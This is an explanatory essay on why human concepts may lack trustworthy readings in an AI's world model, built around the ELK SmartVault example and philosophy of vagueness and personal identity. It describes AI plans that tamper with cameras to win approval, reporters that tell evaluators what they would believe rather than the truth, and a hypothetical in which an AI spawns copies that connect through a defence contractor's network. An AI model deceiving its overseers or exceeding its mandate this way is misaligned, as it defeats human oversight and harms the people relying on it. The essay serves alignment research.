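# Broken translation or indeterminate concept: why a human concept may have no trustworthy reading in an AI's world model

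## Two reasons a state may have no trustworthy human reading

A world model is the internal description of the world that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. People's world models contain diamonds, rooms, thieves and friends. The world model of an AI that learns only to predict well may instead contain, for example, a record of what occupies each point in space, or quantities that no person has a word for. Asking such an AI about diamonds requires a translator, a function that takes a state of the AI's world model and returns the value of a human concept in that state. For "the diamond is in the vault", the value is yes or no.

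People need translators because their goals are about objects in their own world models, a difficulty alignment researchers call the pointers problem. In some states no translation is trustworthy, which can happen for two reasons. The translator may have failed even though the human question has an answer, or the question may have no definite answer in that state for any translator to find.

### The SmartVault

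The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* ("the ELK report"). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced it, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

An AI protects a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions that score best. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.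 A plan that tampers with the camera can therefore score as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

Suppose a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, and the predictor correctly predicts the footage. It could hardly have done so without some internal trace of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues propose extracting this information by attaching a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The reporter is a translator in the sense above. People can supply training answers only for simple episodes, where they are sure what happened.

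At least two functions would do equally well on those episodes. The direct translator looks up the facts in the AI's world model. Suppose the human's world model has an entry for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the AI's has an entry for what is at each position (x, y, z). The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and returns the human value that covers the spot where it finds it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and returns that conclusion. After the theft, the direct translator returns "no" and the human simulator returns "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator must give the same answer in both.

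Perfect training labels do not rule this out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models training mathematically, with an evaluator who grades each answer against their own best guess. It proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

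In this case, nobody doubts that the diamond is gone. The failure is a broken translation, in which the human concept has a definite answer in the state, but the translator gives the wrong one or has no sound basis for any. Early work more or less assumes that failures will be like this. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, starts from the idea that both world models reflect one underlying reality and that a way to map between them exists. Friedl and colleagues give the AI and its developers the same list of variables and let every question pick out exactly one of them. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and it is a large one here because it excludes questions whose meaning doesn't determine an answer.

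### A diamond with every fact known

In another version of the story, nobody touches the camera. Overnight, a machine in the vault takes the diamond apart atom by atom, stores the atoms, and puts them back in the same arrangement on the same pedestal by morning. The AI's world model tracks every atom, and the owner receives the full log in terms they understand. Is the diamond still there?

The vault certainly contains a diamond, but it is harder to say whether it is the one the owner locked up. Someone who takes "the same diamond" to mean the same atoms in the same arrangement will say it is, while someone who requires an unbroken existence as a diamond will say it isn't, because for some hours the vault contained no diamond. Both uses of the phrase fit every diamond anyone has ever owned, and no further measurement would help settle the disagreement.

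Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. They allow that "the same chair" may be ambiguous here, and they don't aim to handle such borderline cases. But they insist it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

Nothing about this is special to machines or atoms. Broadview Press' *The Identity of Animals and People* (2011) retells an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A club stops meeting, and several years later some of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Is it the same club? Everyone knows all the relevant facts and the answer still isn't clear. The members could pick one, but the choice would be arbitrary. (People find this harder to accept about themselves, since, as Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, observes,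 they tend to assume that "will that person be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer.)

### The distinction stated formally

Philosophers of vague language have a tool that fits these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Kit Fine and especially David Lewis treated a vague word as a bundle of precise concepts that closely resemble one another. For "child," each concept might set a different age limit, exact to the day. Each precise version, called a sharpening, agrees with every clear case and settles the unclear ones.

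Let S be the set of states of the AI's world model, and assume that a state includes every fact that could matter to the question. A concept C is a set of sharpenings, each of them a function c that assigns "yes" or "no" to every state in S. A translator T also assigns "yes" or "no" to every state. Then:

- C is determinate in a state s if c(s) is the same for every sharpening c in C.
- C is indeterminate in s if two sharpenings c and c′ in C give c(s) ≠ c′(s).
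- T is broken in s if C is determinate in s and T(s) either differs from the answer that the sharpenings share or matches it without support.

After the theft, the same-atoms and unbroken-existence sharpenings both give "no" for whether the original diamond is on the pedestal. The human simulator gives "yes", so its translation is broken. With the rebuilt diamond, the same-atoms sharpening gives "yes" and the unbroken-existence sharpening gives "no", so the concept is indeterminate. Many statements are still true on both sharpenings, including "there is a diamond on the pedestal" and "either this is the original diamond or it isn't", although neither half of the second statement is true on both.

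A translator has support in a state when its answer depends on the facts that make the concept true or false there. The clause about support is meant to exclude answers that are correct only by luck. If the thief sets the camera to replay old footage, then loses his nerve and leaves empty-handed, the human simulator correctly returns "yes" because the diamond is still there. But it would have returned "yes" even if the thief had taken the diamond, so its answer lacks support.

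One weakness of the definition is that someone has to decide which sharpenings belong to the set. Nobody has a complete list for "diamond", and perhaps nobody could have one. Some states will also be borderline between determinate and indeterminate. The Encyclopedia gives the similar example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning itself. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that people cannot discover. On their view, only one sharpening is correct, and what looks like indeterminacy is ignorance.

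Both faults can occur in one state, such as when the machine rebuilds the diamond in the next room while the camera replays footage of an ordinary night. The correct answer to "Is there a diamond in the vault?" is definitely no, but the human simulator returns "yes". The question "Is the stone next door the one that the owner locked up?" has no definite answer.

Both faults can affect the same question, and fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose the machine rebuilds the diamond on its own pedestal, again behind replayed footage, and we ask whether the original is there. The sharpenings disagree, so the question has no correct answer. The translator still says "yes", based on footage that would look the same if the pedestal were empty. If the owner then settles the concept by choosing the same-atoms sharpening, "yes" becomes correct, but the translation is still broken because the footage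 does not support that answer. If the owner chooses unbroken existence instead, the translator is wrong.

### Where a translation fits

Causal abstraction makes the idea of support more exact. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define when a coarse model of cause and effect fits a finer one. Take a starting condition u and an intervention i, which forces some variables of the fine model to chosen values. One route runs the fine model with the intervention and then translates the resulting state. The other translates the starting condition and the intervention, then runs the coarse model. The coarse model fits if the two routes always end in the same place:

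τ(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ′(u), ω(i))

Here τ translates states, τ′ starting conditions and ω interventions. The human simulator fails this condition. If we remove the diamond from the AI's world model, leave the footage unchanged and then translate, the result is "still there", but removing the diamond from the human's world model gives "gone".

A coarse model may fit a fine one under only some interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its speed v, height h and mass m in the fine model, and by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh in the coarse one. If all three quantities are 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling the mass alone doubles both. But the coarse model has no variable for mass, and changing the mass alone corresponds to no change in it, so it still gives 0.5 and 9.81. The fit is exact if every allowed intervention sets speed, height and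 mass together. Similarly, a translator has a validity region, the set of states in which people can trust its answers.

In trained networks the region can be small. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate short logical expressions and compared its internal workings with simple algorithms for the task. No single algorithm in the combinations they highlight matched the network perfectly on more than about half of the 64 possible inputs. Letting different algorithms cover different inputs raised the share to 75% in one combination and 88% in another. When they required only 80% agreement, every candidate covered all the inputs, so a fairly high average can hide the inputs on which a translation fails.

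A translation can also fit well without support from the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but feeds into nothing. A translation can couple that neuron to the part of the network that makes the next verb singular or plural. Interventions then make gender appear to control the verb, though it never does. Sutter and colleagues also found such spurious matches in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They concluded that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful reading.

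Outside the validity region, the translator's answer loses its support. The equation above does not determine whether the human concept still has an answer there.

### Two lookalikes

An owner who has only the replayed footage cannot tell whether the diamond is there because they lack information. The footage is compatible with several states, and the sharpenings agree within each one, returning "yes" if the diamond is safe and "no" if it is gone. More facts would therefore help this owner. With the rebuilt diamond, there is only one state to consider and the sharpenings disagree within it, so more facts would not help the owner who has the log of atoms.

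The Encyclopedia makes the same distinction between relative borderline cases, where the question is clear but the means of answering it are inadequate, and absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete. It also warns against declaring a case absolute too soon. For example, one can answer "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question seems unanswerable.

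The other lookalike is the empty concept, such as "ghost", which corresponds to nothing in the world. Someone who searches an AI's world model for a counterpart to "ghost" will find none, and may blame the translator. But "Is there a ghost in the vault?" has a definite answer in every state, which is no. Only questions that assume the ghost exists, such as whether it is angry, have no answer. Defining "angry" more precisely won't supply one, so the questioner has to drop the assumption that there is a ghost.

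| Case | What the sharpenings return | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken translation | One answer in the actual state | In the translator, which misses that answer or reaches it without support | The thief has the diamond and the translator returns "yes" |
| Indeterminate concept | Different answers in the actual state | In the concept | The machine has rebuilt the diamond from its atoms |
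| Missing information | One answer within each possible state, but not the same one in all of them | In what the person knows | The owner has only replayed footage |
| Empty concept | "No" in every state | In the concept, which matches nothing | Someone asks about a ghost in the vault |

The line between an empty concept and a poor one is unclear. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who explain the flu by miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease, and an AI that models viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, they would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they would want it to say that miasma was absent. On this reading, "miasma" is a bad description of a real thing. Someone who insists that miasma must be bad air would call the concept empty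 and answer no in both cases.

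## How a human concept can lack an answer: Newtonian mass and copied persons

The rebuilt diamond is an invented case, and a sceptic could reply that thinking harder about diamonds would settle it. Newtonian mass is a real case. Physicists know the relevant facts and have exact equations linking Newton's term "mass" to the quantities they use now, yet it is hard to point to any fact that decides which of those quantities the term stood for.

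### What Newton's "mass" stood for

In Newton's physics, a body's mass has two features. Multiplying it by the body's velocity gives the body's momentum, and it stays the same however fast the body moves. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, no quantity has both features. Rest mass stays the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it grows as the body speeds up:

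m_rel = m_rest / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed relative to whoever measures it, and c is the speed of light.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" stood for relativistic mass or rest mass. If it stood for relativistic mass, Newton was right about momentum but wrong to think that mass never changes with speed; if it stood for rest mass, he was wrong about momentum but right about speed. Newtonians relied on both beliefs, so it would be arbitrary to choose the meaning that makes one true and the other false. Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity the word stood for. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that "mass" partially refers to both.

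Nobody noticed for two centuries because relativistic mass and rest mass barely differ at everyday speeds. At 300 metres per second, a little faster than an airliner, v/c is about one millionth, so the relative difference is roughly ½(v/c)², or 5 parts in 10¹³. For a one-kilogram body, that is half a billionth of a gram. At 0.6 of light speed, √(1 − v²/c²) is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the same body's relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms, 25% more than its rest mass.

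Suppose an AI whose world model includes relativity is tracking a probe that has a rest mass of one kilogram and is moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. Someone who has only Newton's concepts asks whether the probe's mass is more than 1.1 kilograms. The answer is no if "mass" means rest mass and yes if it means relativistic mass, so the question has no answer until someone chooses between them. Nothing is wrong with the translation, and the questioner isn't short of facts, since the AI can calculate both masses to any precision and explain where each comes from.

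At 300 metres per second both sharpenings give "no", and the translator can safely return that. But if the questioner asks whether the mass exceeds one kilogram by more than a tenth of a billionth of a gram, the sharpenings give different answers even at that speed. The speed at which "mass" stops having an answer therefore depends on the question, and it is lower when the question demands more precision.

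Much of what Newtonians said is still true. "A full truck has more mass than an empty one driving beside it" is true on both sharpenings. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true on only one, and "mass is the same at every speed" is true only on the other. Any Newtonian would have accepted both of these last two sentences, but joining them with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both sharpenings. So Newtonians were definitely wrong to accept both, but no fact settles which one was false.

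Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held a rival view. In a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, he argues that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy, so the word "mass" stands for different things in the two theories, even at low speeds, where people can measure both in the same way. If so, an AI that answered a Newtonian's question about mass with either modern number would mistranslate it at every speed. That seems too strong, because Newtonians used their word to predict planetary orbits very accurately, which is hard to explain if nothing the AI could calculate corresponds to it. Field's view can explain this accuracy, since the predictions come out nearly right whichever modern quantity we take the word to mean.

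### Words that meet new cases

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, thought that most words for things in the world have gaps like this one. In 1945 he called this feature open texture and illustrated it with a cat. Suppose the creature next door looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People have no rule for deciding whether it is a very odd cat or a new species, because they have never needed one. Waismann's argument, as Margalit explains it in *Open Texture*, is that no set of rules can settle how to apply such a word in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage all of them.

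Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness in where a word's sharpenings differ. Let E be the set of states that people have met so far, a small part of the full set S. The sharpenings of "child" already differ inside E, on whether particular teenagers count, while the sharpenings of "cat" classify nearly everything in E the same way and differ mostly outside it. Speakers may therefore have agreed about a word for centuries without that agreement extending to states that an AI might bring about.

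Waismann gave two reasons why nobody can conclusively verify a statement about the world. One is open texture, which concerns what people's words mean. The other is that every description of an object is incomplete and a later test might overturn it. This second reason concerns what people know, and it is the problem of the owner who has only replayed footage. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a recent article on the origins of open texture, includes the complaint that Waismann does not satisfactorily distinguish semantic from epistemic points. The complaint is fair, and it affects how to read the example of the cat that comes back to life. That example is a case of indeterminacy only if we already know everything about the creature, including its biology.

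The philosopher Mark Wilson (1982) took the idea further with a story about islanders who have never seen an aircraft. In one version, they first see a plane in flight, call it a bird, and go on using "bird" for planes. In the other, they first find a plane that has crashed in the jungle, treat it as a kind of house, and never think to call it a bird. In both versions, the islanders believe they are using their words as they always have.

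The plane and the islanders' earlier habits are the same in both versions. Only how the islanders first meet the plane differs, and that hardly seems to affect what "bird" meant before then. Wilson's story suggests that before the meeting there was no fact about whether the word covered aircraft. Asking the islanders afterwards would be misleading, because they would answer confidently and all agree. An informed panel, people who judge a case after hearing all the facts in terms they understand, could have the same weakness if the order in which they hear the facts affects their verdict.

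### One traveller, two arrivals

Philosophers have worked out such cases in most detail for the concept of "the same person". The standard thought experiment is Parfit's teletransporter, which the University of Notre Dame's *Puzzles of Survival* quotes. A traveller presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there builds a matching body out of new matter, and the person who wakes up remembers pressing the button.

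Someone who thinks that people go where their mental lives go will say the traveller has arrived, while someone who thinks that people go where their bodies go will say the traveller has died. Both can have the complete log, like the owner of the rebuilt diamond.

Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose machines on Mars and Venus both receive the record, and each builds a body. Call the traveller T, the person on Mars M and the person on Venus V.

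1. M and V are two people. They are on different planets, and one can sleep while the other is awake.
2. Suppose T is identical with both. Identity is symmetric and transitive, so from M = T and T = V it follows that M = V. That contradicts step 1.
3. Suppose T is identical with M alone. Whatever could make M the traveller, such as the memories, the character or the shared record, is equally true of V. Choosing M would be arbitrary.
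4. Suppose T is identical with neither. If the machine on Venus had failed, those who follow the mental life would have said that the traveller woke up on Mars. On this option, whether T wakes up on Mars depends on whether a machine works on a different planet.

The problem also arises outside minds and science fiction. *There are no Criteria of Identity Over Time* starts from an amoeba that divides. Both resulting amoebas are continuous in space and time with the original. If such continuity were enough for identity, the original would be identical with two different amoebas.

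Parfit also described a case in which the scanner leaves the original alive on Earth while a copy wakes up on Mars. *The Branch-line Case*, a set of Pomona College course notes, records a class arguing over whether the person went to Mars, stayed on Earth, died or went to both places. The two candidates are less evenly matched here than when one record is sent to two planets, because the person on Earth still has the original body.

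The four steps refute the simple rule that anyone who continues the traveller's mental life is the traveller, but on their own they do not prove that the concept is indeterminate. Someone could patch the rule by adding "provided that nobody else does so equally well", accept step 4, and say that T has definitely died. That patch is defensible, but so are others. One could even add a tiebreaker in favour of the body completed first. A tiebreaker is arbitrary, but so is any exact age limit for "child", which still counts as a sharpening. If tiebreakers are admissible, "T is M" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. "T is both M and V" is false on all of them.

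Parfit accepted that the question may have no answer. "The traveller woke up on Mars" and "the traveller died and a replica woke up on Mars" can be two descriptions of the same events, and someone who knows the events isn't missing anything. To support this, Parfit imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells with cells copied from someone else. With one cell replaced, the patient clearly survives. With all of them replaced, the patient clearly doesn't. If the question always had an answer, there would have to be a number of cells at which one more makes the difference between life and death, with nothing else to mark it out. Parfit found that very hard to believe. (It is no refutation of epistemicists, who accept that "child" has an exact hidden boundary too.)

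Parfit added that identity is not what matters in survival. If the traveller would have been content to wake up on Mars alone, a second copy on Venus should not make the trip a disaster, because M's relation to T is the same with or without V. Parfit thought that people have reason to care about the continuation of their mental life, which can hold between one person and two others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* presents his theory as an attempt to escape a paradox, in which the question of what makes a person persist, together with some plausible assumptions, leads to a contradiction. On Parfit's account, the traveller can know everything worth knowing about the trip and still have no answer to "Will that be me?"

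David Lewis, whose work on vague words supplied the idea of a sharpening, tried to avoid the contradiction while still holding that identity matters. He held that a person is a whole life extended through time, and that two lives can share a stretch as two roads can share a bridge. On this view, two people were in the scanner all along, one whose life continues on Mars and one whose life continues on Venus. Since M and V were never the same person, the transitivity of identity leads to no contradiction.

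A drawback of this view is that the number of people in the scanner depends on whether a machine on Venus works later that day. Lewis made this easier to accept by proposing that we ordinarily count people who currently share everything as one. But the name "T" applied equally to both lives, so "Will T wake up on Venus?" still has no single answer.

### Two descriptions of one experiment

Bernard Williams (1970) showed how easily the same person can be drawn to both answers. Sider (2001) quotes the central passage at length in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*. In the first description, Alice and Bob volunteer for an experiment in which scientists transfer Alice's memories to Bob's body, and then someone tortures Alice's original body. Most of us can imagine waking up as Alice in Bob's body and feeling lucky to have escaped the torture.

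In the second description, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. They add that by then you will have forgotten the warning, next that you will have forgotten everything else you now remember, and finally that you will have false memories that match someone else's past. None of these additions seems like good news, and Williams thought that fear would still be the proper reaction at the end.

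What happens to the tortured body is the same in both descriptions, yet one suggests that Alice has escaped and the other that she hasn't. But the second description leaves out the person who wakes up in Bob's body with Alice's memories, so the conflict may come from missing information rather than an indeterminate concept. Williams anticipated this objection and added the missing facts one at a time. Hearing that your memories will turn up somewhere else doesn't seem like a reason to stop fearing for your own body. This reply has less force, though, for someone who thinks that where the memories go determines whether Alice has escaped.

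### Why usage may not select one theory

Sider offers a way to decide which sharpenings belong to a concept. On this account, a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with how people use the word and naturalness as a category, which Sider calls "eligibility". People who cannot tell gold from fool's gold may apply "gold" to both, but their word still means gold, because gold is a natural category that fits most of what they say. If several candidates tie for first place, there is no fact about which of them the word means. Sider compares this result to Field's idea and distinguishes it from both ordinary vagueness and ambiguity.

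Sider argues that talk of persons ends in such a tie between bodily and psychological continuity:

- **Fit with use.** In ordinary life the two go together, so everyday talk cannot separate them. Where they come apart, people talk both ways. After a death they say "Grandpa is gone" and also "There's Grandpa, there in the casket". Asked which is literally correct, they tend to resist choosing. Williams's two descriptions show the same wavering about imaginary cases.
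- **Eligibility.** Neither kind of continuity belongs to basic physics, and neither seems to have a simpler basis there. Sider says that ranking one above the other would be like treating Victorian houses as a more natural kind than Tudor ones.
- **No better third candidate.** One could say that either kind of continuity is enough. But people also have negative reactions, such as that Alice is *not* the person in Bob's body, and this candidate conflicts with them.

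Sider holds the first two points tentatively. A new thought experiment might break the tie, or a new distinction might show that one theory is simpler. The argument also depends on what exists for words to refer to. If a person consists of stages spread out through time, there are many ways to string the stages together, and the word "person" could refer to any of the results. But if there is just one enduring thing where each person sits, people can point to it and ask how long it will last, and there may well be an answer. Similarly, if each of us has a soul, the question about the teletransporter is whether the soul is transported too. People might never find out, but only because they lacked information.

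So the claim that questions about copied persons lack a definite answer is conditional. Sider thinks the condition holds, but philosophers who reject it can consistently reject the conclusion. Others keep the usual picture of the world and still defend a definite verdict. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) argues that teletransportation doesn't differ from ordinary survival in any relevant way, so anyone who survives an ordinary day survives the trip too. Opponents will say that ordinary survival differs in a relevant way because it involves a continuous body, and if they are right, the argument fails.

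Sider's rule also gives some reason to doubt that the cases of mass and the islanders are indeterminate. Rest mass is the same for every observer, which might make it the more natural quantity. If so, Newton may have meant rest mass and been wrong about momentum. Similarly, birds are a natural kind with a common ancestry, and islanders who call a plane a bird might be making the same mistake as people who call fool's gold "gold". I don't think either reply is decisive. Relativistic mass, for example, is arguably natural too, since it is the body's total energy divided by c². But the replies show that finding two candidate meanings isn't enough to establish indeterminacy. Someone also has to argue that no candidate is best when use and naturalness are considered together.

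### How people judge these cases

Philosophers are divided about whether a person survives or dies in the teletransporter, though most choose one or the other. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,575 professional philosophers answered a 2020 survey question about a teletransporter that uses new matter. Of these, 34.8% accepted or leaned towards survival alone, and 39.7% accepted or leaned towards death alone. The other 25.5% gave some other response, for which the options included "no fact of the matter", "too unclear to answer" and "agnostic".

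Respondents who chose "no fact of the matter" judged that the question has no determinate answer, those who chose "agnostic" said they didn't know the answer, and those who chose "too unclear to answer" objected to the question itself. The published total combines these responses with others, so it gives only an upper limit for each. At most about a quarter of these philosophers thought that there was no fact of the matter, and around three quarters picked a side.

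The survey also included the case of replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which changes the material but preserves the mental life. Of the 1,016 philosophers who considered it, 27.2% chose only survival and 54.0% chose only death. Yet the psychological view of personal identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 43.7% accepting it or leaning towards it. The two questions were not answered by exactly the same people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many philosophers who favour the psychological view also care about what a person is made of.

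Experiments on people without philosophical training have found similar instability. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about Personal Identity*, tested Williams's claim that framing matters. When asked in general terms what a person needs to survive, people tended to mention memories and other psychological features. When given a concrete case in which a person loses their memories, they made conflicting judgments about whether memory was necessary. These results fit Williams's claim. But most of the emphasis on psychology remained after people had considered the conflicting case, which is some evidence against Sider's tie.

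Other experiments cast doubt on step 2 of the branching argument as an account of how people think. Sara Weaver and John Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, gave people stories in which one person seems to continue in two places. Participants consistently judged that the same person was in both places at once. In the Pomona notes, one student gave the same answer, and the teacher couldn't remember hearing it before in years of teaching the case, perhaps because philosophy students quickly learn not to give it.

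The participants may be making a logical mistake, or they may mean "the same person" in a looser sense, like someone who says that two copies of a novel are the same book. If they mean the looser sense, transitivity causes no contradiction, because they never claimed that M and V were a single individual.

People may therefore disagree about a case for several reasons, including ignorance. In the 2020 survey, 14.9% of philosophers favoured the view that identity is a further fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity. If they are right, the log of every atom omits that fact. Epistemicists would also attribute the disagreement to ignorance, but to ignorance of where the word's hidden boundary lies.

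Some disagreements arise because a word has two senses. "Jack isn't the same person since he joined that cult" usually means that Jack has changed a great deal. Sider notes that one can bully students into taking such remarks back by asking whether Jack was never a young boy. If two people disagree only because one means "similar" and the other means "numerically the same", the question may have a definite answer in each sense, and they can stop arguing once they notice. The boundary between ambiguity and indeterminacy isn't sharp. Sider suspects that the bullied students have switched to the bodily meaning, but he also warns that if philosophers posited a new meaning whenever they disagreed, they could dissolve every dispute, including those that have an answer.

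People's values also affect their verdicts. For *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia told some participants about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Participants were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man when he had changed for the worse. The two changes were meant to be equal in size, so the difference seems to come from how people rate the outcome. Two people who know all the facts and mean the same thing by "person" could still give opposite answers because they admire different things.

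So a split vote does not establish that a concept is indeterminate, and Wilson's islanders show that even a unanimous vote would not establish that it is determinate. We have better evidence of indeterminacy when two candidates agree wherever people have used the word, disagree in the new state, and tie on every ground anyone can find for preferring one. Field's case comes close to meeting these conditions, apart from the worry about naturalness. So do copied persons, provided that the world contains enough candidates and no souls.

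### Counting AI systems

Unlike people, AI systems are already copied every day. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a legal example set in 2030. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, offers to speed up a user's home internet. The user accepts, and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Are the eighteen Claudes one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory?

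In the story, an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the connections, and nobody can find it. Better records would help find it, since some process did send the authorisation, but they would not help count the AIs. As Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!*, one can determine which technical processes produced a reply without determining what, or how many, AI entities were involved.

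According to the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers several candidates for what "the AI" in a conversation might be: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread across many machines, and a thread that links the successive stages of the conversation. He prefers the thread. Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the abstract of a May 2026 talk, describes what we talk to as virtual entities bound to threads of conversational memory.

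The candidates can differ in ordinary use. Suppose someone spends a morning talking to one model, then copies the conversation into two windows. One window continues with the same model, and the other switches to a newer model with much the same manner. Is the AI in either window the one from the morning?

| If "the AI" is | Left window, same model | Right window, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes | No |
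| The hardware | Only if the same machines happen to run it | Only if the same machines happen to run it |
| The conversation thread | It has a claim, but so does the right window | It has a claim, but so does the left window |
| The character | Yes | Yes, if the newer model really shares it |

The thread raises the same problem as the traveller with two arrivals, because two windows continue one memory equally well and the thread cannot be identical with both. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), whose proposal Loi summarises, would rule out the right-hand window, because on their account a change of model ends a virtual instance even if the conversation continues. They also consider grouping stretches of activity by "persona regions", which are areas of a model's internal activity associated with a particular character. The grouping could be within one instance or across all instances of a model,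 and these two options also give different counts. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such regions as preliminary.

Loi separates the character from the individual. People who use Claude a lot sometimes read an unfamiliar text and think "this is so Claude", much as a listener can recognise a guitarist's style in a new solo. Loi proposes that they may be recognising a real and recurring set of dispositions, and describes what an experiment would need to test this, such as hiding the brand and removing familiar phrases. Even reliable recognition wouldn't identify an individual, because several systems can share a character and one system can change its character. So "Is this the same AI?" might have no answer even when, under the right conditions, "Is this the same character?" has a definite one.

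"The same AI" may be less determinate than "the same person". Bodies and mental lives have stayed together throughout human history, so people had a settled use of "person" long before anyone imagined a teletransporter. Models, machines, threads and characters separate whenever someone updates a model or opens a second window. In terms of open texture, the disagreement over "the same AI" already arises inside E, the set of states that people have met.

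The choice of candidate has legal consequences. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that courts might need. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that did wrong and gives it a reason to behave differently. Thin identity often doesn't require counting the AIs, because one person may be responsible for all eighteen Claudes however a court divides them up. Thick identity does require a count, and Arbel and colleagues argue that the technology alone doesn't determine the units, since no model, instance or thread reliably has goals of its own.

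## Leaving unclear cases unanswered, and the problem of knowing where to stop

If a human question has no answer in some states, the simplest response is to stop requiring one in those states. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues do this by aiming for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting an AI to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. The Alignment Research Center has called these "straightforward" questions. Narrow elicitation doesn't involve teaching people new concepts or deciding what an old concept should mean in a borderline case. An AI can meet this goal even if important events occur that people have no way of asking about.

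### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues require that the AI not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. They don't formally define knowing, but they list signs that together make a convincing case of failure. The question has to be clearly about something in the world whose effects people roughly understand. The AI has to understand how people talk about that thing, and its own success at prediction has to depend on it. The two answers also have to be very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them has to be large compared with any ambiguity in how the quantity is defined.

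The probe moving at 0.6 of light speed illustrates this last condition and shows that an indeterminate concept can still leave most answers definitely wrong. A translator could give a Newtonian either 1 kilogram or 1.25 kilograms as the probe's mass without failing, but 40 kilograms would be a failure because no sharpening of "mass" gives a value close to that.

For the SmartVault, the central kind of failure is a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running. Christiano and colleagues consider it a marginal case if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, and they don't want to reject a method for mishandling that case.

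They suggest a similar standard for scoring an AI's answers in training. For each answer, a procedure generates an alternative, and a human judge gives a penalty of 1 if the answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. This keeps arbitrary human choices from teaching the AI to imitate its judges. But in the case of the rebuilt diamond, "yes" and "no" both get a penalty of 0, so training doesn't punish a confident answer or reward the AI for pointing out that the question is unclear. A translator could meet the narrow standard and still return "yes" to every question that has no answer, and its user would need some other way to find out which answers to ignore.

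### Ambiguity as a warning sign

One practical reason to start with clear cases is that every method Christiano and colleagues examined has failures nobody would dispute, so researchers don't yet need to argue about the disputable ones. If a method passed all the clear tests, they could then look for cases in which nobody knows what the translator should do.

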